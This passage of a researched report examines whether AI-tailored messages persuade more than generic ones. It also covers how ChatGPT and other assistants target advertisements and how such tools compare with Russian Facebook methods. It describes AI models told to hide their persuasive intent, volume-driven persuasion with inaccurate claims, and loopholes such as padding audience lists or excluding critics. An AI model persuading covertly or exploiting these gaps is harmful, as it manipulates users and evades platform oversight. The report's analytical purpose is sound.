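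Most of these tests compared a message matched to the reader with one matched to somebody else, so they cannot show whether either kind persuades more than a generic message. Only the last study, with 297 people, included a generic message. ChatGPT wrote each participant an advertisement for a weekend in Rome that suited their most pronounced trait. People who saw this version first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw the generic advertisement first. The same method produced no significant gain for Nike trainers.

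Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used only political material. They scored ten real Facebook advertisements for their appeal to people who are open to new experiences. British participants then rated how persuasive the advertisements were. Ratings fell slightly as the gap between a person's openness and the advertisement's score widened, with a coefficient of −0.07 among 440 people and −0.08 in a second sample of about 800.

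The researchers next tested written tailoring by having language models rewrite the advertisements for more open or less open readers. The coefficient shrank to −0.01 with GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and to −0.03 with ChatGPT. Rewriting by these early-2023 models therefore had less than half the effect of choosing among existing advertisements.

Simchon and colleagues calculate that a good match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they count a person as persuaded if that person rates the advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale, which is much less than changing a vote. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, point out that people can think better of a message without changing their attitude. To defend their measure, Simchon and colleagues cite a review in which self-reported persuasion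 had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but a correlation of that size leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

### Tailored text against a general message

A stricter test measures people's support for a policy and includes a general message from the same writer for comparison. Hackenburg and Margetts ran such a test with 8,587 Americans in July 2023 and reported it in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, ethnicity, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions.

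For some participants, the model tailored the argument to between one and nine of their attributes. For others, it used incorrect attributes or no personal data. A control group read nothing. The table shows each version's effect on support, in percentage points above the control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong attributes | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
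| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The apparent effect of tailoring depends on what it is compared with. Tailored messages did 4.8 points better than no message and 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones, but 1.4 points worse than general ones. Only the 4.8-point difference is clearly more than chance. A researcher who compared tailored messages only with no message might have credited tailoring with all 4.8 points.

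The comparison with the general message has a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points, so the data make an advantage of more than about 1 point unlikely. Hackenburg and Margetts call the general version the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it to be persuasive and nobody tested it against alternatives. Tappin and his colleagues tested several messages and kept the most persuasive, so Hackenburg and Margetts's general message should have been easier to beat than theirs.

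The results also differed by issue. On digital privacy, the tailored argument did slightly better than the general one, but an argument tailored to the wrong person did equally well, so knowledge of the reader can't explain the difference. On NATO, using the wrong attributes removed nearly the whole effect, which resembles the loss from mistaken selection in the mining town. Extra attributes helped little. Each one changed the effect by an average of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

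### The dispute with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the personality studies, objected in a published letter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) respond to two of their arguments in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*.

GPT-4 barely personalised its messages, as Hackenburg and Margetts accept. Readers of a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a general one to say that their message would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. The experiment therefore tested only weak tailoring. But the weakness came from the model, which had been given the data and told to use them, so a campaign using GPT-4 in 2023 would have had the same problem.

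Teeny and Matz also argue that the researchers supplied the wrong data, and that personality or moral values would have worked better than "simple sociodemographics". They reason that a message based on an attribute can do little to persuade someone who doesn't consider that attribute important. Hackenburg and Margetts find this argument puzzling and reply that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that real campaigns have such data but seldom know anyone's personality. They add that their experiment measured changes in attitude directly, while several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite did not.

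The reply is convincing about what campaigns could do with voter records, but less so about an assistant, which may have information that neither side tested. A voter file might show that a man is 58 and lives in a mining town, while his chats might show that he blames the government for closing the mine. He plainly cares about this complaint, so it meets the condition that Teeny and Matz set. Hackenburg and Margetts don't rule out a gain from such data either. They describe their result as a probable lower bound and expect that later models or richer information may improve on it.

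### Tailoring during a conversation

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that older microtargeting involved no dialogue and required someone to profile each person and write each message. Language models may remove both limits, so researchers have repeated the comparison with live conversations between people and models.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI models argued against participants' positions in two experiments, one on immigration and one on another topic. Participants read a generic message, read one tailored to them, or conversed with the model. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control conditions, and neither tailoring nor conversation was demonstrably better than the generic message. One version in the immigration experiment used motivational interviewing,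 a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. It was the version most like asking the man with the bus route how the closure has affected his family, and the only one that did not change attitudes.

The result people most often cite in favour of tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues, who tested live debates, varying both the opponent (a human or GPT-4) and whether that opponent had personal data. According to Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, GPT-4 with personal data persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did on a wide range of political topics. That advantage could reflect the model's skill at arguing as well as the data. Yazan and colleagues also report that personalisation worked on opinions of low or middling strength but failed on strong ones. A person with a grievance usually has a strong opinion,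 so a tailored argument against it may achieve very little.

A later set of experiments shows the importance of comparing a personalised chatbot with an unpersonalised one. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue with people about politics, using preferences the participants had stated. In a retrospective analysis of three experiments, they found personalisation to be the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with a group that received unpersonalised answers, and found no significant difference. The earlier pattern may have arisen because models refer more to the preferences of forthcoming people, who may also be easier to persuade.

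The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which compared personalisation with other possible causes of persuasion among about 77,000 people. Yazan and colleagues summarise the result as another failure of personalisation.

To study people with no prior opinion, Yazan and colleagues invented a city, Harborview, whose experts recommended a risk budget for a flood barrier. They asked 407 people in Britain how confident they were in the experts. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Everyone got the same counter-arguments, but the assistant explained them to half the participants in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. In each group, the assistant also used praise and emojis with half the participants.

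Plain answers lowered confidence in the experts the most. When the assistant kept a neutral tone but referred to the person's background, confidence fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. Praise and emojis without such references had almost the same effect. When the assistant used both, confidence fell by 3.6 points less than with plain answers, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these changes detectably affected decisions. In every version, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

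The 7-point loss is uncertain, because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect somewhat bigger effects. The tailoring was also unusually clumsy. The assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background", which a political operator would be unlikely to do, and then added about 21 words of analogy unrelated to floods. Yet the experiment does show that knowing a fact about somebody doesn't help when the fact is unrelated to the argument. A grievance about the mine, unlike a hobby, would bear directly on a message about the government.

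### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the experiments differ in the facts that the researchers used and in what the matched message had to beat.

| Experiment | Form | Facts used | Compared with | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and others, as described by MIT News | Selection among fixed videos | One to four attributes | Best advertisement in a large trial | Up to 70 per cent; no more from extra attributes |
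| Simchon and colleagues | Selection, then AI rewriting | Openness to experience | Less well matched advertisements | Slightly higher ratings |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | AI-written advertisements | Most pronounced personality trait | Generic AI-written advertisement | $117 for a trip; no clear gain for trainers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | AI-written arguments | One to nine of ten demographic and political facts | General argument by the same model | −1.4 points, not significant |
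| Lin and colleagues, fourth experiment | Live dialogue | Stated political preferences | Dialogue without personalisation | None significant |
| Yazan and colleagues | Live dialogue | Job, studies, hobbies | Same arguments without the references | About −7 points in a neutral tone |

Targeting by party alone increased persuasion in the video experiment, but tailoring GPT-4's messages to party and many other attributes did not, so the personal information available to each system cannot by itself explain the results. One difference is how each system learned to use that information. Tappin's model had data on how thousands of people responded to each advertisement, so it could learn that a given video worked on Republicans. GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to a 58-year-old Republican without such data. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that these inferences may produce stereotypes that put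 the reader off. An assistant that inferred what would appeal to aggrieved residents would run the same risk, unless its operator had data on people's responses to correct it.

General arguments by AI have also become very hard to improve on. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in live text conversations with people in Britain. The researchers instructed the models to argue with information and did not test tailoring. The AI moved attitudes about 14 percentage points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

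The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention several possible reasons why more claims persuade more, including that a longer list is more likely to contain an argument the person is receptive to. If that is right, a model can get part of the benefit of tailoring by making many arguments, without knowing anything about the person.

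This would help explain why the benefit of matching was clearer for advertisements than for chatbots. A short video or a Facebook post has room for one or two points, so it matters which ones the viewer gets. An assistant that writes 300 words at a time can fit more points, so the choice matters less, though one that answers in a sentence or two would be more like an advertisement.

Results also depend on how differently people respond to the same message. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research in which persuasive political messages moved people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. When that happens, matching the message to the person adds little. Most Americans have no personal quarrel over sanctions on China or digital privacy, so they respond to messages on these subjects in similar ways. Divisive messages provoke sharply different responses, so studies of milder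 subjects probably understate how much a divisive message gains from choosing who receives it. These studies offer little evidence on whether writing a new version for each receptive person would add anything.

### Converting people and intensifying what they believe

Converting someone means moving them towards a position they did not hold. Intensifying means making someone who already holds it feel more strongly, dislike the other side more, or act on the belief. Attitude scales measure conversion well but intensification poorly. If a resident already scores 95 out of 100 for agreement that the government betrayed the town, a message can raise his score by at most 5 points, even if it moves him from grumbling to organising a march or threatening a councillor.

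The best evidence on people who already agree comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain, AI models instructed to hide their persuasive purpose tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the right of asylum seekers to work. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate page. Conversations averaged about seven minutes.

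The AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something nonpolitical. When the researchers divided participants by their earlier views, they found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who had.

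The researchers had not planned this division in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. It is plausible, since someone who already opposes factory farming needs only some encouragement to sign, while an opponent of the petition has to change their mind first. The researchers also checked whether supporters' attitudes had failed to shift only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

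In a result relevant to the dispute over personalisation, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, an instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for signing, at 16.2 points. The best for signing, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, a true correlation of about 0.5 would also fit the data, so the evidence that the two effects are unrelated is weaker than the evidence that each exists.

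Hackenburg and Margetts and the 77,000-person study both measured attitudes, so neither result shows that tailoring would fail to produce action. The petition experiments don't settle the question either, because they did not compare personalised with general arguments.

One of the eight strategies comes close to what a divisive advertiser does. It told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice. Participants' own ratings suggest that it stirred those emotions, and it raised signing by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points. It was no more effective than helping people plan when and how they would act, which raised signing by 21.2 points. The outrage was about issues such as the treatment of pigs or disabled children, and the researchers did not report whether it turned into hostility towards people on the other side.

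All of these actions required little of participants, and the researchers paid them to take part in the conversations. Effects may also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation. Fading over months hardly matters to a campaign that wants people at a rally this week, but it matters a great deal to one that wants lasting resentment, unless the assistant keeps returning to the subject.

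Carrillo and colleagues had Italian participants talk to the same model about the same subject in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants said how firmly they still held their original arguments. But the researchers' software prompted the model to look for fallacies in what participants wrote, so it acted as a critic, whereas the case of interest here is an assistant that agrees with the user.

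Simchon and colleagues cite two earlier studies of targeted advertising whose results are closer to mobilisation than to conversion. In one, microtargeted Facebook advertisements on highly salient issues raised turnout in close contests. In the other, microtargeting kept voters from deserting a party they had initially favoured. Although neither outcome is anger, both suggest that matching can affect sympathisers in ways that a test of conversion would miss.

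None of the tailoring experiments above measured anger or hostility to the other side among people who already agreed with the message. This is a serious gap, because the case for treating an assistant as a successor to the Russian advertisements depends on how that group reacts.

A direct test would start with people who believe that somebody betrayed their town. Researchers would randomly assign each person to an assistant that uses this grievance to argue for an action, an assistant that argues equally hard for the same action without mentioning the grievance, or a chat about something else. They would then measure participants' anger, their feelings about the people they blame, and whether they took a real action, such as signing a petition, and do so again some weeks later.

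Such a test would be expensive. If about half of the participants would sign anyway, researchers would need nearly 2,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 4 percentage points between the two persuasive assistants. For a belief that one person in a hundred holds, they would have to screen roughly half a million people to fill both groups. An ethics board might well refuse to allow the test, because it would deliberately make people angrier at their neighbours. A milder version could use a grievance against a distant institution, such as a bank or a rail company, and not mention any group whose members participants might meet in the street.

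The comparison between the two persuasive assistants is the one that tests the effect of targeting. If both left people equally angry and equally ready to act, the danger would come from persuasive AI in general, and removing the assistant's knowledge of its users would not reduce it.

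## What advertisers can select inside AI assistants

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some adults in the United States. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). These advertisers can describe in ordinary language the people and conversations they want to reach. OpenAI does not let them advertise on politics or contested social issues, and it keeps all advertisements out of some conversations. ChatGPT's advertisers therefore have several of the selection tools that the Russian agency used on Facebook, and mainly OpenAI's rules keep them from using those tools for divisive messages.

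### How an advertisement reaches a chat

ChatGPT shows advertisements to adults on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan. OpenAI explains how these ads work in two help pages, both titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, one for advertisers and one for users.

An advertiser on ChatGPT first sets an objective, such as views or clicks, then a budget and the places where the advertisement may appear. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* lists country, state, city and postal code as location options. The minimum budget in the United States is $25 a day. The listed campaign settings do not include age, sex, ethnicity or interests.

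Advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints" in a text box, whereas on Facebook they chose from a menu of interests. The hints describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit the advertisement. OpenAI advises advertisers to say what they offer, who may want it and when. Its software treats the hints as guidance, so an advertisement can appear in a chat that contains none of the advertiser's words, and may not appear in one that contains them all.

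Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, describes how the technology news site 404 Media tested this by buying two advertisements. Both told users that ChatGPT isn't private and that OpenAI hires people to read their chats. In the hint, 404 Media asked for "people searching for topics that discuss privacy", people asking about the privacy of ChatGPT itself, and people asking about current technology. An advertiser can therefore describe an audience by its worries, and OpenAI's review accepted a message critical of OpenAI. The purchase doesn't show how accurately the hint found worried people.

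Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026), in *CHO-Bench*, measured how much hints can help. They had no access to ChatGPT's own ranking software, so they built substitutes from publicly available models and ranked the same advertisements with and without hints, more than a million times. Some of the substitutes gave each text a numerical similarity to the user's question and scored the advertisement with hints as follows:

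score = ½ × similarity of the advertisement's text + ½ × similarity of its closest hint

Suppose an advertisement's text has a similarity of 0.30 to the question and its closest hint has a similarity of 0.50. The advertisement's score rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which places it above a rival that scores 0.35. On average, hints moved an advertisement up 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the data and the type of hint. They raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points. Hints about the customer moved an advertisement up about 0.06 of a place more than hints about the product.

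Only the closest hint counts, so an advertiser gains by writing many. In one set-up, going from three hints to a hundred increased the gain from 1.3 places to 3.2. This resembles the Russian formulas, where each interest added with "or" brought in more people. The real advantage is probably smaller, because Zhang and colleagues gave hints to one advertisement at a time and none to its rivals.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI then uses a custom language model to work out what the user wants over several turns and to run the auction. The resulting ad can be only loosely related to what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a real case in which someone asked how to build muscle and saw an advertisement for high-protein meals from HelloFresh, a meal-kit company. The user had not mentioned meals, but ChatGPT's answer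 had discussed protein.

Inferring from a lost bus route that someone believes the government betrayed the town would take a similar step, but a less reliable one.

If a user leaves personalisation on, OpenAI can also select advertisements using past chats, stored memories and reactions to earlier ones. It can use ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current chat too, so a fact the user mentioned months ago may affect which advertisement appears if ChatGPT brings it up again. Users who turn personalisation off still see advertisements, but OpenAI selects them using the current chat and basic facts such as general location and language. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where stricter rules on profiling apply.

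### The auction and the space below the answer

When several advertisements suit a chat, OpenAI holds what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It does not publish the formula. In a common version, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. The numbers here are invented:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
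|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | $3.00 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

B wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 a click. High relevance works like a discount, so an advertiser whose message strongly suits a few people can beat a richer one whose message mildly suits everybody. This is a minor saving for a soap company, but it would make the most receptive audience the cheapest to reach with a divisive message, if OpenAI accepted the message.

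A relevance score can also vary with who the user appears to be. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o rated the same advertisement ten times for each of two queries that differed only in a demographic phrase. For engineering jobs, it gave one "good" and nine "fair" ratings when the query referred to men, but three "fair" and seven "bad" when it referred to women. The researchers selected cases with large differences, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o ranks advertisements in ChatGPT. But if an assistant did use such ratings to choose advertisements, an advertiser could reach mostly men or mostly women without mentioning sex.

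The winning advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label, a title of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 100 and an image. OpenAI says that advertisements never influence the answers and that ChatGPT can't see them unless the user shares one. The advertiser selects the audience but writes the words in advance, so the message isn't automatically tailored. The experiment by Tappin and his colleagues suggests that this isn't a great disadvantage, because what worked there was choosing among finished advertisements. The most-clicked Russian advertisements were about as short as these.

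Advertisers can still tailor messages by hand. OpenAI recommends dividing a campaign into several groups of ads to test different themes, and each group can have its own hints. The campaigners with the closed fire station could write one group for northerners and another for southerners, if ads on that subject were allowed.

OpenAI gives advertisers total views and clicks, without chats or names, but lets them add tracking codes to their links. An advertiser who used a different code for each set of hints would know which set had probably brought a visitor to the website. If the visitor then entered an email address, the advertiser could link it to those hints and learn part of what the software had inferred from the chat, without seeing the chat itself.

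### Advertisements that answer back

A user can also message some advertisers through their advertisements, and OpenAI promises on its help page that the advertiser will see only those messages. In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly began testing such a format, called Sponsored Agents. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's partnership with Smartly, an advertising-technology firm that was already running a similar format on Meta's platforms. Clicking on the advertisement there opens a separate window, in which a shopping agent asks what the customer wants and adjusts its recommendations. Smartly, which sells the format, says it produces five times the sales of Meta's basic advertisements.

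This format would change the comparison with Facebook more than hints do, because the advertiser would receive the user's own words, could ask follow-up questions and could write each reply for that person. Someone who opens such a window has chosen to talk to a company, so concealment is a smaller worry than if the advertiser wrote part of ChatGPT's own answer. A political version would conflict with both the advertising rules and OpenAI's separate ban on campaign chatbots.

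### Uploaded contact lists

Advertisers can also upload their own lists of people. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, these lists may contain email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to accounts. The advertiser can then show a campaign only to people on the list, hide it from them, or bid more or less to reach them.

An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to show a campaign only to people on a list or to change its bid for them. The bid can range from a tenth of its normal level to ten times that. In the invented auction, if the user were on A's list and A had doubled its bid for people on it, A's score would rise from 2.0 to 4.0, and A would beat B and pay $5.40 a click. Being on a list doesn't guarantee that a person will see the advertisement, as an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out to Cox, but it can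 make that much more likely.

The minimum prevents an advertiser from selecting a single street by name. OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" when it launched its advertising in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and the minimum is the clearest one so far. But an advertiser who wanted to reach 2,000 people could add 23,000 others to the list and accept the waste. OpenAI applies the minimum again after the advertiser excludes people, but its instructions don't mention doing so when the advertiser narrows a list by postal code. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, OpenAI's terms also forbid lists bought from data brokers, so advertisers may upload only data they collected themselves.

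OpenAI no longer sets a minimum size for lists of people whom an advertiser wants to exclude from a campaign, according to the trade publication PPC Land. OpenAI's rules of July 2026 had required any list to match at least 25,000 users. The change helps a shop that wants to stop advertising to last week's 300 customers, but an advertiser could also use it to hide an advertisement from the 300 journalists and researchers most likely to write about it. The Russian agency could only choose sympathetic audiences and hope that they included few critics. Excluding critics individually would be more precise, although many of them would presumably use ChatGPT with an address that the advertiser doesn't have, or pay for a plan without advertisements.

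### What OpenAI's rules keep out

The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) has separate rules for what an ad may say and where it may appear.

The content rules would exclude nearly everything that made the Russian advertisements notorious. Advertisers may not argue for or against candidates, parties, laws or government actions, and may not encourage or discourage voting. They may not present a contested social issue as a matter of public controversy, or refer meaningfully to abortion, immigration, race, religion or gender identity. Government bodies, including local councils, may not advertise even routine notices such as a new bus timetable.

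OpenAI's placement rules apply to every advertisement, whatever the product. They keep advertisements out of conversations that involve political advocacy or persuasion, or that focus on contentious social, cultural or identity issues. They also exclude conversations that show signs of personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. People in these circumstances often feel wronged, so the rules keep advertisements out of many of the chats where a grievance would be easiest to find.

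It does not remove all of them. OpenAI considers whether the sensitive subject is central to the chat, so a passing reference doesn't necessarily exclude the chat. If the man with the housing application mentions that he may lose his flat, his chat should be closed to advertisers. If he only wants help with the form, and complains in half a sentence about families who arrived last year, it may well stay open to them. Grievances often come up like this, in the middle of a request for something else. The rule is still reasonable from OpenAI's point of view, because excluding every chat that mentions politics in passing would remove many harmless ones.

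OpenAI tells users that advertisements can't appear near politics or personal health, but figures from SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* suggest that these limits are loose in practice. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, found advertisements on 26 per cent of commercial prompts in ChatGPT and on 29 per cent of those about healthcare. Advertisements also appeared on prompts about news and politics, where more than half were unrelated to the subject. These findings may be compatible with OpenAI's statement, since a commercial prompt about health can be about toothbrushes and one about news can be about subscriptions.

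Across all subjects, about one in seven advertisements were unrelated to the topic of the prompt, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. This is evidence that the system does not select advertisements very precisely. If it makes this many errors with ordinary products, it would probably make more when matching advertisements to grievances.

Enforcement is mostly automatic. OpenAI's models and classifiers check the advertiser, the advertisement and the website it links to, and send some cases to people. OpenAI lists the title, text, images and landing page among the things it reviews, but not the context hints. If it does not check them, a harmless advertisement for a family-history service could be approved even if its hints harmfully targeted people who fear that newcomers are replacing their way of life.

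The rules also change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August. In that time OpenAI allowed some approved advertisers to run health and finance ads, which it had at first barred. It has not announced a similar plan for political ads, but allowing them would require little new technology.

### The first audit

In August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first systematic study of who sees advertisements in ChatGPT. Communicate Online describes the study in *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from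 191 advertisers, about one advertisement for every 35 conversations. SE Ranking found a much higher rate, at least partly because it used only commercial prompts.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of an advertisement were multiplied by 0.98. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A factor of 0.98 looks negligible, but it applies again with every $1,000, so for a difference of $50,000:

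0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an account in the poorer neighbourhood received an advertisement in 4 per cent of its conversations, the odds would be 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.042. Multiplying those odds by 0.36 gives 0.015, so an account in the richer neighbourhood would receive an advertisement in about 1.5 per cent of its conversations.

The figure of 0.36 is approximate. The published ratio of 0.98 could have been anything from 0.975 to 0.985 before rounding, which would put the result for $50,000 between 0.28 and 0.47. The figure also assumes that each $1,000 has the same effect at every level of income. Although the researchers ran a very large number of conversations, they had only 91 accounts with which to compare neighbourhoods.

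Lurie and colleagues do not conclude that anyone set out to target poorer people, and they could not have shown it from their data. Advertisers might have chosen certain postal codes for reasons unrelated to income, or valued some audiences more than others. The simulated accounts might also have had somewhat different conversations. The income figure is for the neighbourhood each account represented, and the pattern could have arisen without OpenAI estimating any user's income.

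The result also concerns whether an advertisement appeared, not which one. A platform could show more advertisements in poor neighbourhoods while showing everyone the same ones, whereas the Russian formulas determined who received a particular message. Most of the advertisements the researchers collected were for consumer goods, so the audit contains little that could divide people.

The study found no significant link between race and ad delivery, but it warns that its sample was too small to settle the question. This result most needs a larger study, because race was the attribute that the Russian agency's formulas picked out most strongly on Facebook.

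### Copilot, Meta AI, Google and assistants without advertising

Other companies have combined advertising and conversation differently. Qiu and Mei compared the companies' own descriptions as of May 2026.

Microsoft places advertisements below Copilot's answers and uses the whole conversation in a session to choose them. Copilot adds an introduction, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", explaining how the advertisement relates to the chat. This goes further than ChatGPT because Copilot tailors the introduction to the conversation, although the advertiser's own text stays fixed. Advertisers don't buy space in Copilot separately. Microsoft's software selects which of their existing campaigns suit a chat.

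Microsoft's researchers expect such systems to find more opportunities to advertise as they improve. When Zuo and colleagues tested AdsWorldEngine on real users, it increased advertisement coverage by 74 per cent and revenue per thousand by 22 per cent, even though it penalised unsuitable advertisements more heavily. As a system gets better at inferring unstated wishes, it will place advertisements in chats where nobody asked for a product.

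Unlike OpenAI, Meta has disclosed no paid advertisements inside its assistant's chats, but it may use what people tell Meta AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its other platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. When it announced the practice in October 2025, Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade-union membership to show people advertisements.

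Meta's system is the closest of those here to a direct successor of the one the Russian agency used, because its chats feed the same kind of advertising platform. Facebook also carries political advertising, so it matters how Meta's software classifies a chat. "The government shut our mine" is probably a political view, but "I've been out of work since the mine shut" might count as a fact about employment. An advertiser could not select either remark from a menu, but delivery optimisation could still use the second to predict who will respond to an advertisement about lost jobs.

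Google shows advertisements around and sometimes within AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. They come from advertisers' ordinary search and shopping campaigns and go through Google's existing auction. SE Ranking also found advertisements on 29 per cent of commercial prompts in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but on fewer than 3 per cent of those about healthcare, a tenth of ChatGPT's rate. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January 2026 it had no current plans for advertisements in Gemini, its separate assistant app. Qiu and Mei found none documented there in May.

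Anthropic has said that its assistant, Claude, will stay free of advertisements and unrequested product placements. Perplexity, an AI search company, shows products that people can buy in the chat but says advertisers cannot pay to be included. Qiu and Mei found no official description of paid advertising in Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat. When an assistant has no advertisers, there is one fewer party with a motive to select people, but the assistant may still learn as much about its users as one that has them.

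### The Russian agency's methods, one at a time

ChatGPT has the most fully documented system, so it allows the closest comparison with what the agency used on Facebook.

| What the agency used | Status in ChatGPT | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by place | Exists | Down to postal codes |
| Selection by interest | Exists in another form | Free-text hints that the software matches to chats |
| Labels for age, ethnicity or political leaning | Absent from the campaign settings | A hint can describe such people in words |
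| A tool that suggested more interests | Exists in another form | OpenAI's software can draft hints from the advertiser's website |
| Look-alike audiences | Absent from the audience options | The agency seldom used them |
| Delivery optimisation | Exists | OpenAI's software controls delivery and can favour likely clicks |
| Divisive messages and calls not to vote | Barred by policy alone | Automated review, with some human checks |
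| A false American identity | Barred by policy, with some checks | Some new accounts can at first advertise only in their home country |
| Pages to follow, with free posts | Absent | Advertisements lead outside ChatGPT |

Free-text hints are easier for an outsider to use than Facebook's interests were. Somebody in St Petersburg had to know, or let Facebook suggest, that "Hispanidad" would reach Hispanic Americans. With hints, an advertiser would only have to describe the people and let the software find them. But the advertiser would be less certain of reaching them. A Facebook user kept the label "African-American history" from week to week, while a ChatGPT user matches a hint only when a chat, or something in the user's history, brings up the subject.

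The ban on divisive messages would stop "Don't go to vote" if the review worked as OpenAI describes. It would be less effective against the advertisements that, in Kim's account, the agency used for recruitment. The one for Pan-African art and design, for example, might pass as an advertisement for an ordinary cultural product, and its text would not reveal what the same sender planned to write later.

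The sender would have more trouble disguising itself than in 2016. OpenAI requires advertisers to be truthful about who they are and who owns them. Some new accounts must also verify their identity and spend a certain amount at home before they can advertise abroad. A company posing as two video-makers from Atlanta would need convincing documents or a real American willing to open the account.

Most of the agency's advertisements led to another Facebook page, which people could follow with one click to see its unpaid posts regularly. ChatGPT has no pages to follow, and OpenAI forbids advertisements that link straight to a messaging group. An advertiser can send people to a website or a public profile elsewhere, but has to persuade them to return without ChatGPT's help.

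## Campaigns and covert operators that run their own chatbots

An advertiser in ChatGPT influences who sees a message but not what the assistant writes. A campaign that runs its own chatbot writes the assistant's instructions, reads every reply and can keep what people tell it. American campaigns used such chatbots openly in 2026. Covert operators, including a group of researchers on Reddit and people working for Russia and China, have used AI to write under false names. Most of these operators found it harder to reach people than to produce messages.

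### Chatbots that text voters

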